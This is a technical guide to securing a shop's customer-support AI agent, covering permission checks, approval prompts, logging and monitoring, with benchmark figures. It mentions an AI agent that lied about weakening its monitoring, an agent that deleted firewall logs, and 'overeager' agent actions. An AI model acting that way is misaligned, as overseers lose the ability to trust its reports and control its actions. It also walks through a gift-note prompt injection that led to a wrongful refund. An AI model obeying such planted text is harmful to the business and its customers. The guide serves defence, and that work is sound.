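*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that checks both the tool and the values in each call. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model writes a list of permitted calls based on the user's request. A conventional program then enforces the list. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only narrow the list take effect at once, but those that widen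 it, which made up 6% of the total, need approval.

In the main test, the team automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. Attack success still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The table below shows the corresponding task completion rates from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), along with results from Alhindi and Kodathala. Each cell shows the rate without the restriction, then with it.

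| Restriction and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: tools and values, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | 54.0% → 61.3% |
| Alhindi: tools only, GPT-4o mini | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% | 46% → 43% |
| Kodathala: approved payees, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% | 60% → 40% |
| Kodathala: approved payees, Claude Fable 5 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% | 0% → 0% |

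The rows can't be compared directly because the tests used different models and different parts of the benchmark. Every attack that succeeded against Alhindi's restrictions used only tools that the user's task required. In about half of them, the agent needed the payment tool to pay a bill but used it to pay the attacker instead. Limiting the agent's tools can't stop those payments, but checking the recipient can.

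Alhindi's limits were also close to ideal, since they came from the benchmark's own solution to each task. A team that grants permissions before it knows the task would have to grant more. The drop in completed tasks from 68% to 58% could be chance, though, because the test included only 37 tasks without attacks, each run three times.

Checking values can also block legitimate work. Kodathala's list of approved payees blocked one legitimate first payment to someone new, and the test was so small that this reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Neither model had fallen for the attack without the list, so on this measure the list blocked some useful work and prevented no attacks. Across the two models, it did block seven calls that served the attacker's purpose, including payments and two password changes, though none would have completed the attack as the benchmark scores it.

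CaMeL, a 2025 design, imposes a stricter separation. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model reads untrusted material but has no tools. A program tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse a payment if the recipient's details came from an email. In a comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59.

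Other accounts of CaMeL are more favorable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs tasks about as well as an unprotected agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in performance modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning. SecureClaw's developers were comparing their own system with two rivals and had to adapt both rivals, which may explain some of the difference. Progent also did worse in their comparison, where at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeded (about 3%), than in its own developers' tests.

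The shop's agent does the same few jobs all day, so its engineers can write the rules once instead of having a model write new ones for each request. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a list written at the start of each task and never changed reduced attack success to 2.5%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that Progent with hand-written rules stopped every attack in the areas tested.

A general office assistant is harder to restrict. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that change as the agent works. GPT-4o completed about half of these tasks under attack without any defence, and every defence built on GPT-4o sharply reduced that share. How much restrictions reduce task completion therefore depends on how predictable the work is.

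GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are old models, and newer ones often resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without added defenses. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks on an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time. But resistance varies between models. Kodathala tried eight other attack scenarios on 15 models from 2026. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each refused four. Mellafe Zuvic reports that cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60% of tests on average, compared with 19% for the most capable models. A shop that rents a cheap model for 2,000 conversations a day therefore has more to gain from permission checks than the AgentDojo results for newer models suggest.

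### The case for access first, and the trouble with approval

The best argument for putting access controls first is that they don't depend on recognising an attack. *SoK* advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A permission check still works if it does. In Alhindi's tests, the hijacked agents made 2,095 calls to tools they did not have permission to use, and the system refused every one without identifying any as an attack. It would also refuse an action that the agent attempted without instruction, if that action exceeded the agent's permissions.

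Alhindi also replaced the model with a program that pursued the attacker's goal directly, as if the attacker had completely taken over the agent. Limits on tools still blocked 73% of the attacks. The remaining 27% needed only tools that the task required, so stopping them would take checks on values, human approval or monitoring.

The main objection is that useful agents need broad access. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that permissions broad enough for every task a general assistant might perform will let many attacks through, while permissions written for one task will block the others. Refusals also create work for support staff, who get 40 more cases a day if the shop's agent turns away 2% of conversations that it could have handled.

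This objection is much stronger for general assistants than for the shop. The shop's agent has three tools and a predictable job, so the shop can restrict most of its permissions without customers noticing. Refunds and email should come first, because the shop can't reliably recover money or recall a message once sent. Order lookup should follow soon after, because a dishonest customer could ask for someone else's address and read it in the chat even if email were restricted.

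When an agent does broader work, the usual compromise is to leave its permissions wide and ask a person to approve risky actions. People review these requests poorly when they are frequent or hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

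In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested ways of approving an AI agent's actions with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on a second AI model to review the actions, and a third wrote rules in advance. The rules could allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first.

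The standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. The agent carried out 148 unrequested actions in this group, 133 of them with a person's approval. The figures imply that about 60% of unrequested actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with roughly 40% when people judged every action and 46% with the AI reviewer.

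In Yan's study, the group that saw the most prompts did best, so the results do not show that more prompts make people careless. The study simulated only a single day, which is too short to measure fatigue that builds up over months. More worryingly, even in a study about permissions, people who were judging every action let through about two in five of the actions that nobody had asked for.

An approval prompt may not contain what the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about actions that look harmless alone but complete a harmful sequence. An employee who sees only "Refund £140 to customer 2217?" has little basis for refusing. The shop should also show the order, the customer's complaint, any earlier refunds and the reason the agent gave.

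Better access controls also leave people fewer actions to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its programming agent, Claude Code, produced 84% fewer approval prompts when a sandbox limited what it could reach and actions within those limits were approved automatically. The figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it measures prompts, not attacks prevented. It is still a reason to put the other restrictions in place before relying on approval.

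Checking only large refunds would also save the shop time. If 200 conversations a day end in a refund, checking every refund for two minutes would take almost seven hours. If only ten of those refunds exceed £100, checking just those would take 20 minutes. An attacker could avoid the check by requesting several £99 refunds, so the payment system should also limit the total for each customer and each day.

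## Logging: which records to keep first

A refund can pass every check described so far and still be wrong. The example shop can find out what happened only if the gateway, the program between the agent and its tools, has kept a record of each tool call.

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper notices that a customer received £85 for a coffee grinder that nobody returned. An engineer looks up the payment number in the gateway's log and finds the conversation it came from. The log holds four records for that conversation, all from the same agent on behalf of customer 2290.

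| Time (UTC) | Tool | Arguments | Permission decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Order lookup | Order 7731 | Allowed | Grinder, £85, delivered, one gift note |
| 02:14:15 | Refund | Order 7731, £120 | Refused: customer paid £85 | No payment |
| 02:14:21 | Refund | Order 7731, £85 | Allowed | Paid to the original card |
| 02:14:26 | Email | Customer 2290, refund notice | Allowed | Sent |

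The order belonged to the customer and the amount was under the £100 limit, so the gateway applied its rules correctly. The payment matches a gateway record, so nobody used a stolen key. The remaining possible cause is the gift note, which the agent read eight seconds before it first asked for a refund. The engineer opens the stored text of the lookup and finds that the customer used the note for prompt injection, by claiming at checkout that a manager had approved the refund. The engineer can now search other conversations for similar notes, and the shop can stop passing gift notes to the agent.

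### What one record contains

The engineer needed eight fields.

| Field | Value for the £85 refund | What the shop can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:21 UTC | Whether the agent read the note before or after the refund |
| Agent identity | Support agent 1 | Which agent to stop |
| Person | Customer 2290, logged in | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Tool | Refund | Whether the agent moved money or only promised to |
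| Arguments | Order 7731, £85 | Which order the agent refunded, and for how much |
| Permission decision | Allowed, rules version 6 | Whether a rule was too loose or something bypassed the gateway |
| Result | Paid, with payment number | Whether the money left the shop's account |
| Session number | 48113 | Which lookup, refund and email belong together |

The session number is easy to overlook, but it shows which tool calls belong to the same conversation. The shop's agent makes a tool call about every four seconds on average, and many conversations overlap, so an engineer can't group the calls by time alone.

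Ordinary system logs supply only part of this. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries, gives a baseline that includes the time, session, user, command and a unique event number, but no field for the rule that allowed an action or the person a program acted for.

Proposals designed for agents would log more. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that stores what the model requested separately from what the software then ran. When a person approves an action, it also stores the approver's identity and the wording of the prompt they saw. If one of the shop's employees approved a fraudulent £140 refund, that wording would help show whether the employee was careless or had too little information. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026)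 gives a sample record that links each call to the agent's plan and to the permission token it used. An investigator could then list every call that used a particular token after the plan changed.

Records are much easier to search if each fact has its own field. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and searched for one safety rule's decision. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the right field returned just that match. The size of the gap means little, because the team wrote both the incident and the queries, and compared its recorder with a plain log rather than a commercial product. Still, an engineer investigating an incident would benefit from having fewer irrelevant results to read.

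Experts disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns and some AI companies' contracts may forbid storing it. The shop can manage without it. Reasoning may suggest where to look, but an agent's account of its own conduct can be false, as it was when one of OpenAI's agents denied having weakened its monitoring. In the opinion article *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One, argues that the software that enforces permissions should make and record each decision independently of the model's reasoning. The gateway does this when it records "allowed, rules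 version 6".

### Ranking the sources

Tool calls are one of seven kinds of record the shop could keep. The order below is a judgement based on how many questions the shop could answer with each kind, whether it could answer them with another kind, and how much work and storage each takes.

| Order | Source | What it reveals | Volume at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and permission changes | Who could do what at the time | A few a week |
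| 2 | Tool calls | What the agent did | 20,000 a day |
| 3 | Credential use | Whether anyone used a key without the gateway | About one entry per tool call |
| 4 | Network requests | Whether the agent contacted anything unexpected | Low, as few destinations are open |
| 5 | Retrieved documents | What the agent read before it acted | Several per conversation |
| 6 | Prompts and replies | What the customer asked and the agent answered | Most of the storage |
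| 7 | Model and instruction versions | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour | A few a month |

Records of identity and permission changes come first because the other records are hard to interpret without them. If someone raised the refund limit to £1,000 on Tuesday and restored it on Wednesday, Tuesday's large refunds would look like a gateway failure without a record of the change. These changes are also few enough for an engineer to read every one.

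Credential use ranks third because a thief with the payment key doesn't go through the gateway and leaves no tool-call record. The payment company's log would still include the thief's payments. A payment in that log without a matching gateway record means that someone used the key directly or that the gateway failed to log a call.

The shop needs records of network requests less than many other teams do, because its gateway can reach only a few destinations. For an agent that browses the web or runs code, these records belong second on the list. Both agent products that IBM's researchers tested could connect to outside servers, and some of that traffic would have appeared only in a network record.

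Records of model and instruction versions rank last because they rarely show who did what. The shop should still keep them from the first day, since each change takes only one line to record. They can also reveal an unauthorised change of model, according to the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS.

No experiment has tested this order, and even for conventional systems there is little evidence about which logs work best. *Beyond Collection* (Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026), which describes itself as the first systematic comparison of three common log formats, found significant differences in how well the formats captured signs of an attack. Its tests used 50 known attacks on ordinary server software, none of which targeted an AI agent.

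*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, an official Australian-led guide from May 2025, loosely ranks the types of equipment whose logs should go to a SIEM, a central system that searches security logs and raises alerts. Software that watches individual computers comes first, followed by network devices and the servers that manage Windows accounts. Cloud services come eighth, containers ninth and databases tenth. The guide has no category for AI agents.

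The 2024 guide puts critical systems and data likely to be targeted at the top of its list. An agent that can issue refunds and read customer records surely qualifies, so the shop's agent belongs near the top, even though the order above seems to leave it until late and the guide places user application logs eleventh out of 16 sources. The guide's ranking for cloud services also resembles the order above, with permission changes ahead of the records of calls to individual services.

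The official lists and the shop's list therefore mostly serve different purposes. The official lists cover a whole organisation, where an attacker is more likely to start with a laptop or firewall than with an AI agent. A team without logs from those machines should not spend its whole logging budget on the agent.

*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* strongly discourages using a SIEM to store all logs and recommends adding sources gradually. The shop could send its SIEM permission changes, refusals and refunds, and keep the other agent records in cheaper storage.

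### Planning logs from the investigator's question

A ranked list can still produce logs that nobody uses. Saul's planning method is meant to avoid this. For each business function, the team writes down the questions an investigator would ask, then the log that would answer each one, then the exact search to run. The result is a reference card, which for the shop might begin like this:

| Business function | Investigation question | Log source | Query |
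|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Which refunds did the agent issue overnight? | Gateway | Allowed refund calls since 18:00, grouped by customer |
| Refunds | Did anyone use the payment key directly? | Payment company and gateway | Payments with no matching gateway record |
| Customer privacy | Did the agent open one customer's order for another? | Gateway and order system | Lookups where the order's owner is not the logged-in customer |
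| Customer email | Who received a message containing a false promise? | Email supplier | Messages sent with the agent's key that contain the phrase |

The team finds gaps in its logs when it tries to fill in the last column. If the gateway's records don't name the logged-in customer, nobody can write the third query, and the shop learns this before an incident. Saul advises teams to rank these gaps by how much the missing answer would hurt the business. The team then checks that it keeps each log long enough, and rehearses by simulating an incident and asking analysts to retrieve the evidence.

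The rehearsal can be small. One of the shop's engineers could pick a refund from three months ago and ask the other to explain it from the logs alone. That would show whether the records still exist, whether the second engineer can access them and whether the queries work.

### Storage and retention

Storage is cheap at the shop's scale. If each of its 20,000 daily tool calls produces 1 KB of metadata (the eight fields without the full text), the log grows by 20 MB a day, or about 7.3 GB a year. That estimate is probably high, since the events that Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded took between 272 and 512 bytes each. Keeping the full text of everything the agent read and wrote might take 20 KB per call. That would add up to 400 MB a day, or about 146 GB a year, which could fit on a single laptop.

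Saving the model's entire input at every step can multiply the total, because each input repeats the whole conversation so far. If each of ten calls adds 20 KB of new text, the conversation contains 200 KB, but the system stores 20 + 40 + … + 200 = 1,100 KB. The yearly total rises from 146 GB to about 800 GB. The shop can avoid this by saving only what is new at each step and saving its standing instructions once per version. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide to agents also warns that repetitive, loosely structured logs obscure useful information.

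Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's logging guide, organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and some malicious software waits 70 to 200 days before doing visible harm. Default retention periods are often too short, and many systems overwrite their oldest entries when they run out of space.

OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare intrusion, so a company that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence by then.

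Saul advises keeping logs for at least the average time a team takes to detect an incident. It is safer to plan for the slowest plausible discovery and add time for the investigation. If half of all incidents are discovered after 10 days and half after 190, the average is 100 days, but a log kept for 100 days would have lost the beginning of every slow incident. The average also omits undiscovered incidents. The team needs a way to suspend deletion once it suspects an incident.

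Tiered retention keeps this affordable. Recent records stay in "hot" storage, where engineers can search them immediately, while older ones move to slower and cheaper "cold" storage. The shop could choose these periods:

| Records | Kept for | Size when full |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every call | 2 years, with the latest 90 days in hot storage | 14.6 GB |
| Full text of conversations with a refund, about 200 a day | 2 years | 29.2 GB |
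| Full text of all other conversations | 90 days | 32.4 GB |

The total is about 76 GB. If the shop discovers a privacy breach after a year, it will still know whose orders the agent opened and when, but it will no longer have the wording of most conversations. The shop might accept that loss because old conversations are themselves a privacy risk. The law may require the shop to keep logs for longer.

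### Protection from alteration

A log is weak evidence if the agent under investigation could have edited it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. Those rules would have stopped the update agent described earlier from deleting the firewall logs. The cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, also calls for logs that agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

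At the shop, the gateway should write the log to an account that no agent can use, and it should be able to add records but not change or delete them. It should write one entry before it contacts the payment company and another when the company replies. If the system fails between the two, staff will see that the second entry is missing and know to check whether the customer has already received the money. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises organisations to back up logs, store them on a separate part of the network and record who opens them.

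A hash chain makes tampering detectable by including in each record a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501.

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain log revealed none of the changes, while a hash chain revealed nine out of ten. The chain missed only changes to the final record, because no later record held its hash. Adding a fingerprint for each batch of 100 records revealed all the changes. With these protections, recording an event took about 50 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's reply time.

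An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash. To detect that, the shop needs a copy of a recent fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, at a projected cost of about $2.30 per 100,000 events. This would cost the shop roughly $170 a year, with little benefit unless it expected a dispute with another company and the two could not agree on a neutral record-keeper. The team considers a hash chain and storage that prevents overwriting enough for internal investigations.

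None of this proves that a log is complete or accurate. A hash chain protects the records that reach it, but an action that bypasses the gateway leaves no record. An intruder who has taken over the gateway could also write false records. The best check is a log that somebody else keeps, which is another reason to compare the refunds in the gateway's log with those in the payment company's.

### The privacy risk of stored prompts

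Logging the full text of conversations makes incidents easier to investigate, but it also makes a stolen log more damaging. Customers tell a support agent their addresses, their complaints and sometimes their health problems. The messages between the software and the model contain even more. Pirch and colleagues point out that sensitive data can appear in intermediate messages that the user never sees. For example, an order lookup may return a phone number and a purchase history when the customer asked only about a delivery date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is a high-value target for this reason.

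If the shop had stored no text, its engineer would never have found the gift note. No one could have recreated the conversation afterwards either, because a model may give different answers to the same input. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore considers it essential to keep the model's raw output, and also recommends privacy controls for stored prompts.

A reasonable compromise is to store the text separately from the metadata. Engineers can search the metadata freely, but the text is encrypted and someone must approve each request to read it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, every event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys.

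Separate keys can also help with deletion. If the shop encrypts each conversation with an independent key, it can make the text unreadable by destroying that key, without breaking the hash chain. Deleting an event's key isn't enough in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, because the system can recalculate it from a key for the whole batch. Whether destroying keys counts as deletion under European privacy law depends on the circumstances, including whether the remaining metadata still identifies someone.

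Passwords, access tokens and card numbers should never enter the log. The gateway can remove them before it writes each entry, and it can record a token's reference number so that investigators can still trace the token's use.

### How much existing agents record

Many agents seem to lack these records by default. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard inventory of what an agent may do and what evidence it leaves. Dutta and Moharir completed the inventory for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands and PrivateGPT, and used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to check whether it had the fields a reviewer would need. They also scored each agent's auditability out of 100, based on which events it logs, how long it keeps the logs, how well it protects them from tampering, and whether it tracks changes to instructions and tools.

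Coding agents scored highest, but averaged only 34.6. Multi-agent systems came next, and agents that retrieve documents to answer questions scored lowest, averaging 21.0. Seven of the 13 agents were highly autonomous and had high-risk tools, so some systems with weak records could cause harm.

The scores are based on each agent's declared configuration. Dutta and Moharir did not attack the agents or ask anyone to investigate an incident, so a score of 34.6 does not mean that investigators could solve 35% of cases. The sample is also small, with thirteen agents across three types. Organisations that deploy these agents can add their own logging, and the scores are best read as a warning that they will have to do much of that work.

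*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says developers should build the ability to record inputs, tool calls and results, and deployers should configure it, protect the logs and use them. Organizations buying a finished agent should therefore ask before signing whether they can export a record of every tool call, because they may not be able to add that capability later.

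The inventory may also help after deployment. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' inventories, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their software identified every one. The test covered only kinds of change that the inventory already describes. Even so, comparing inventories automatically before each release is an easy way to notice that someone has turned off logging.

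### Whether logs should come first

The main argument for starting with logs is that missing records can't be created later, whereas a refund limit added later works just as well once it is in place. Access controls and monitoring also depend partly on logs.

The first records to keep are the text the agent read, the reply it gave and the reason the gateway allowed the action, because these are lost if they aren't logged at the time. The payment company will probably still have its list of refunds, and the order system will still have its orders.

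However, logs alone prevent almost nothing. In the earlier example of 300 wrongful refunds, a limit of 50 a night would have prevented 250. To save as much money using a log, the shop would have to recover five-sixths of the money from customers, many of whom will have spent it. A log also can't undo the harm if the agent reveals a customer's address to a stranger.

A limit works better with a log, which helps engineers find the fault while the limit slows the losses. If nobody finds the fault, the agent can pay out another 50 refunds every night, and after six nights the shop has lost as much as it would have without the limit.

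The shop can avoid most of this conflict by dividing the logging work. These estimates are guesses, like those for the access controls:

| Task | Engineers' days |
|---|---|
| Switch on existing logs and extend their retention | 1 |
| Make the gateway write all eight fields | 3 |
| Move the log to a separate, protected account | 2 |
| Store encrypted full text | 4 |
| Write the reference card and rehearse | 2 |

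The first task should come before almost everything else, because it takes one day and the payment, email and cloud services may already be deleting useful records. A refund limit should come next. The shop can then add the gateway's records and permission checks together, since the same program handles both and already has most of the information needed. Encrypted text can wait until the shop has restricted refunds and email. Logging takes 12 days and access controls take 30, which leaves 18 of the year's 60 days.

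Goli argues that an agent that only summarises public documents needs less logging and fewer limits than one that moves money. When a team already suspects an intrusion, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying the evidence before containment, because clearing an agent's memory may remove both the attacker's instructions and the only record of them. If money is still leaving the account, though, the shop should first block refunds at the payment company, which stops the loss and leaves the agent's memory intact.

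## Monitoring: what to watch and how quickly to act

The shop paid £85 to the customer who hid an instruction in a gift note, and nobody noticed until the bookkeeper checked the accounts. But the gateway's log showed that it had refused a £120 refund and that the agent had requested a smaller one six seconds later. A monitor could have raised an alert at that point.

### One alert, from event to containment

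Suppose the shop adds one rule that raises an alert whenever the gateway allows a refund in a conversation where it has already refused one. The £85 refund goes through at 02:14:21 and triggers an alert, which gives the engineer on call the session number, both refund requests and the text the agent had read. The engineer finds the gift note and, after about 15 minutes, decides the alert is real. The engineer then switches off the agent's refund tool and looks for similar notes in other orders. The agent can still answer questions.

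That response is fast, but still too late to save the £85. It is also optimistic, because at a small firm most of the delay is the wait for a person to look at the alert. The shop has two engineers and no night shift, so the alert would probably wait until 09:00, by which time the agent would have handled about 560 more conversations.

To avoid that wait, the shop can run the rule inside the gateway before the payment, so that a suspicious refund stays on hold until morning. It can also let some alerts switch off refunds automatically. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise describes monitoring that triggers either automated safeguards or human review.

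### Rules, baselines and a second model

A fixed rule compares each event with a condition an engineer wrote. A statistical baseline describes the agent's usual behaviour, such as refunds per hour, and triggers an alert when that behaviour changes. A team can also have a second AI model read sessions and judge whether the agent's actions fit what the user asked for.

| Monitor | Cost | Delay | Can catch | Tends to miss |
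|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Hours to write, almost nothing to run | Under a second | Events the engineers foresaw, such as a payment with no gateway record | Anything they didn't foresee |
| Statistical baseline | Weeks of records, then regular adjustment | Minutes to a day, while counts build up | Bursts of refunds, or a key in use at odd hours | Small or slow misuse that looks ordinary |
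| Second model | A fee for every session | Seconds to minutes | A refund the customer never asked for | Cases where it is unclear what the user allowed |

Fixed rules that search for suspicious words do badly. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark in which 8.1% of agent sessions involve rogue behaviour, a broad set of text patterns caught 86% of the rogue sessions but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A model that read the sessions caught 95.4% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. The paper also cites 2025 research in which pattern-based filters had false positive rates of 30% to 60%. The shop's refund rule should do much better, because it checks a fact about two gateway decisions rather than anyone's wording.

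To set a baseline, a team must know what normal activity looks like, and many don't. In a survey by the security company Abnormal AI, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). A baseline is easier for the shop to set because its agent does the same few tasks every day. Counting tool calls would reveal the kind of breakdown that the Australian Signals Directorate describes, in which a small flaw makes agents keep handing unclear subtasks to one another until they strain the system. But the same count would probably raise a false alert during every January sale, and it would miss the gift note because one £85 refund is normal.

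The usual objection to a second model is cost. At 20 KB of new text per tool call, a session comes to about 200 KB, or roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for). Reading all 2,000 daily sessions would use 100 million tokens a day, which would cost the shop £36,500 a year at an assumed price of £1 per million. If the model read only the gateway's 1 KB of metadata per call, the bill would fall to about £1,800, plus a little for the customers' messages.

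The shorter input can also be safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, for the company's programming agent. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway it toward a bad decision, or tool results, which could contain planted text. When Anthropic added both back, the classifier did worse. At the shop, such a classifier would never receive the gift note, but it might still flag a refund that the customer hadn't requested.

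Large deployments combine monitors that use little compute with monitors that use more. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. A model that uses little compute screens every event and passes doubtful ones to a second stage. That stage investigates them, and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five layers for its internal agents: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews sessions, an investigating agent, automated investigation, and people.

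A company that rents its model usually can't install probes. Probes are also more prone to false alerts in long sessions, because they check continuously and each check is another chance to raise one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) found that probes flagged more of 3,217 harmless sessions, which were up to a million tokens long, than models that classified whole sessions did.

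### How many alerts are real

Suppose one session in 10,000 at the shop is an attack. This rate is invented but plausible for a shop that nobody has specifically targeted. With 2,000 sessions a day, there is an attack every five days on average. Suppose also that a monitor detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions (its false positive rate).

Precision is the share of alerts that are real. If *b* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

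precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here that gives 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%. The table compares this monitor with one that raises a tenth as many false alerts.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts a day | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| False alerts a day | 20 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8% |
| Reading time, at 15 minutes an alert | 5 hours a day | 33 minutes a day |
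| Reading time over a year | 230 working days | 25 working days |

With the first monitor, an engineer would dismiss about 111 false alerts for each real one, and few people would still be reading carefully by the hundredth. Reading the second monitor's alerts alone would take 25 days, but the shop's engineers have only 18 left after access controls and logging.

Better detection barely improves precision. A monitor that caught every attack would still have a precision of 1.0% if its false positive rate stayed at 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the shop would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless sessions. If attacks rose to one in 1,000 sessions, the first monitor's precision would rise to 8%.

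A monitor's precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision in deployment. *StepShield* reports that about 60% of its model reader's alerts were real when one session in 12 was rogue. At the shop's rate of one in 10,000, the same monitor would raise about 112 false alerts a day, and fewer than 0.2% of its alerts would be real.

### Letting a model dismiss the false alerts

Since people can't read 20 alerts a day, a team might have a model read them first. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on alerts from simulated attacks on a company. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, which cut them from 33 a day to about three. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that gave it evidence of an attack.

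If the shop had the same results, its daily alerts would fall from 20 to about two, but its detection rate would fall from 90% to between 43% and 58%. That is a bad tradeoff if the alerts protect a payment key. It might be acceptable for low-value alerts that nobody would otherwise read.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the model can find the relevant records. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared six ways of having models investigate 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from attacks. With five of the methods, between 97 and 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing. The paper's own method cut that to ten and missed only seven attacks, though it had the advantage of being built after its developers had studied how the others failed. For the shop, this is another reason to finish the log before buying a model to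 read it.

### Published rates for working monitors

Uber's system is one of the few with published figures from everyday use. On its developers' own benchmark, it detected 67% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. This doesn't establish that its false alarm rate is zero, because a monitor that wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless tasks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in 260. On AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the evidence on permissions, the same system detected every attack but raised three false alarms in 93 tasks.

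Over ten months in production at Uber, the system uncovered hundreds of credentials that employees had accidentally shared outside the company. Li and colleagues used those findings to build a layer that blocks such leaks, and report that it had 97.2% precision. That is far above the shop's 0.9%, probably because credentials are easier to recognise than attacks and employees expose them more often. The figure covers only this layer, so it doesn't show how many of the system's attack alerts were real.

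Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first blocked. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

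| Monitor and test | Detected | False positives | False alerts a day at the shop's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, own benchmark | 67% of attacks | 0 of 260 tasks | 0 to about 22 |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo | All attacks | 3 of 93 tasks | 65 |
| *StepShield*, model reader | 95.4% of rogue sessions | 5.6% of sessions | 112 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83% of overeager actions | 0.4% of tool calls | 80 |

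Anthropic's 0.4% error rate is per tool call, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% per-session rate in the alert calculation. The shop's agent makes ten calls per session, so if the errors are independent, about 4% of harmless sessions would contain at least one.

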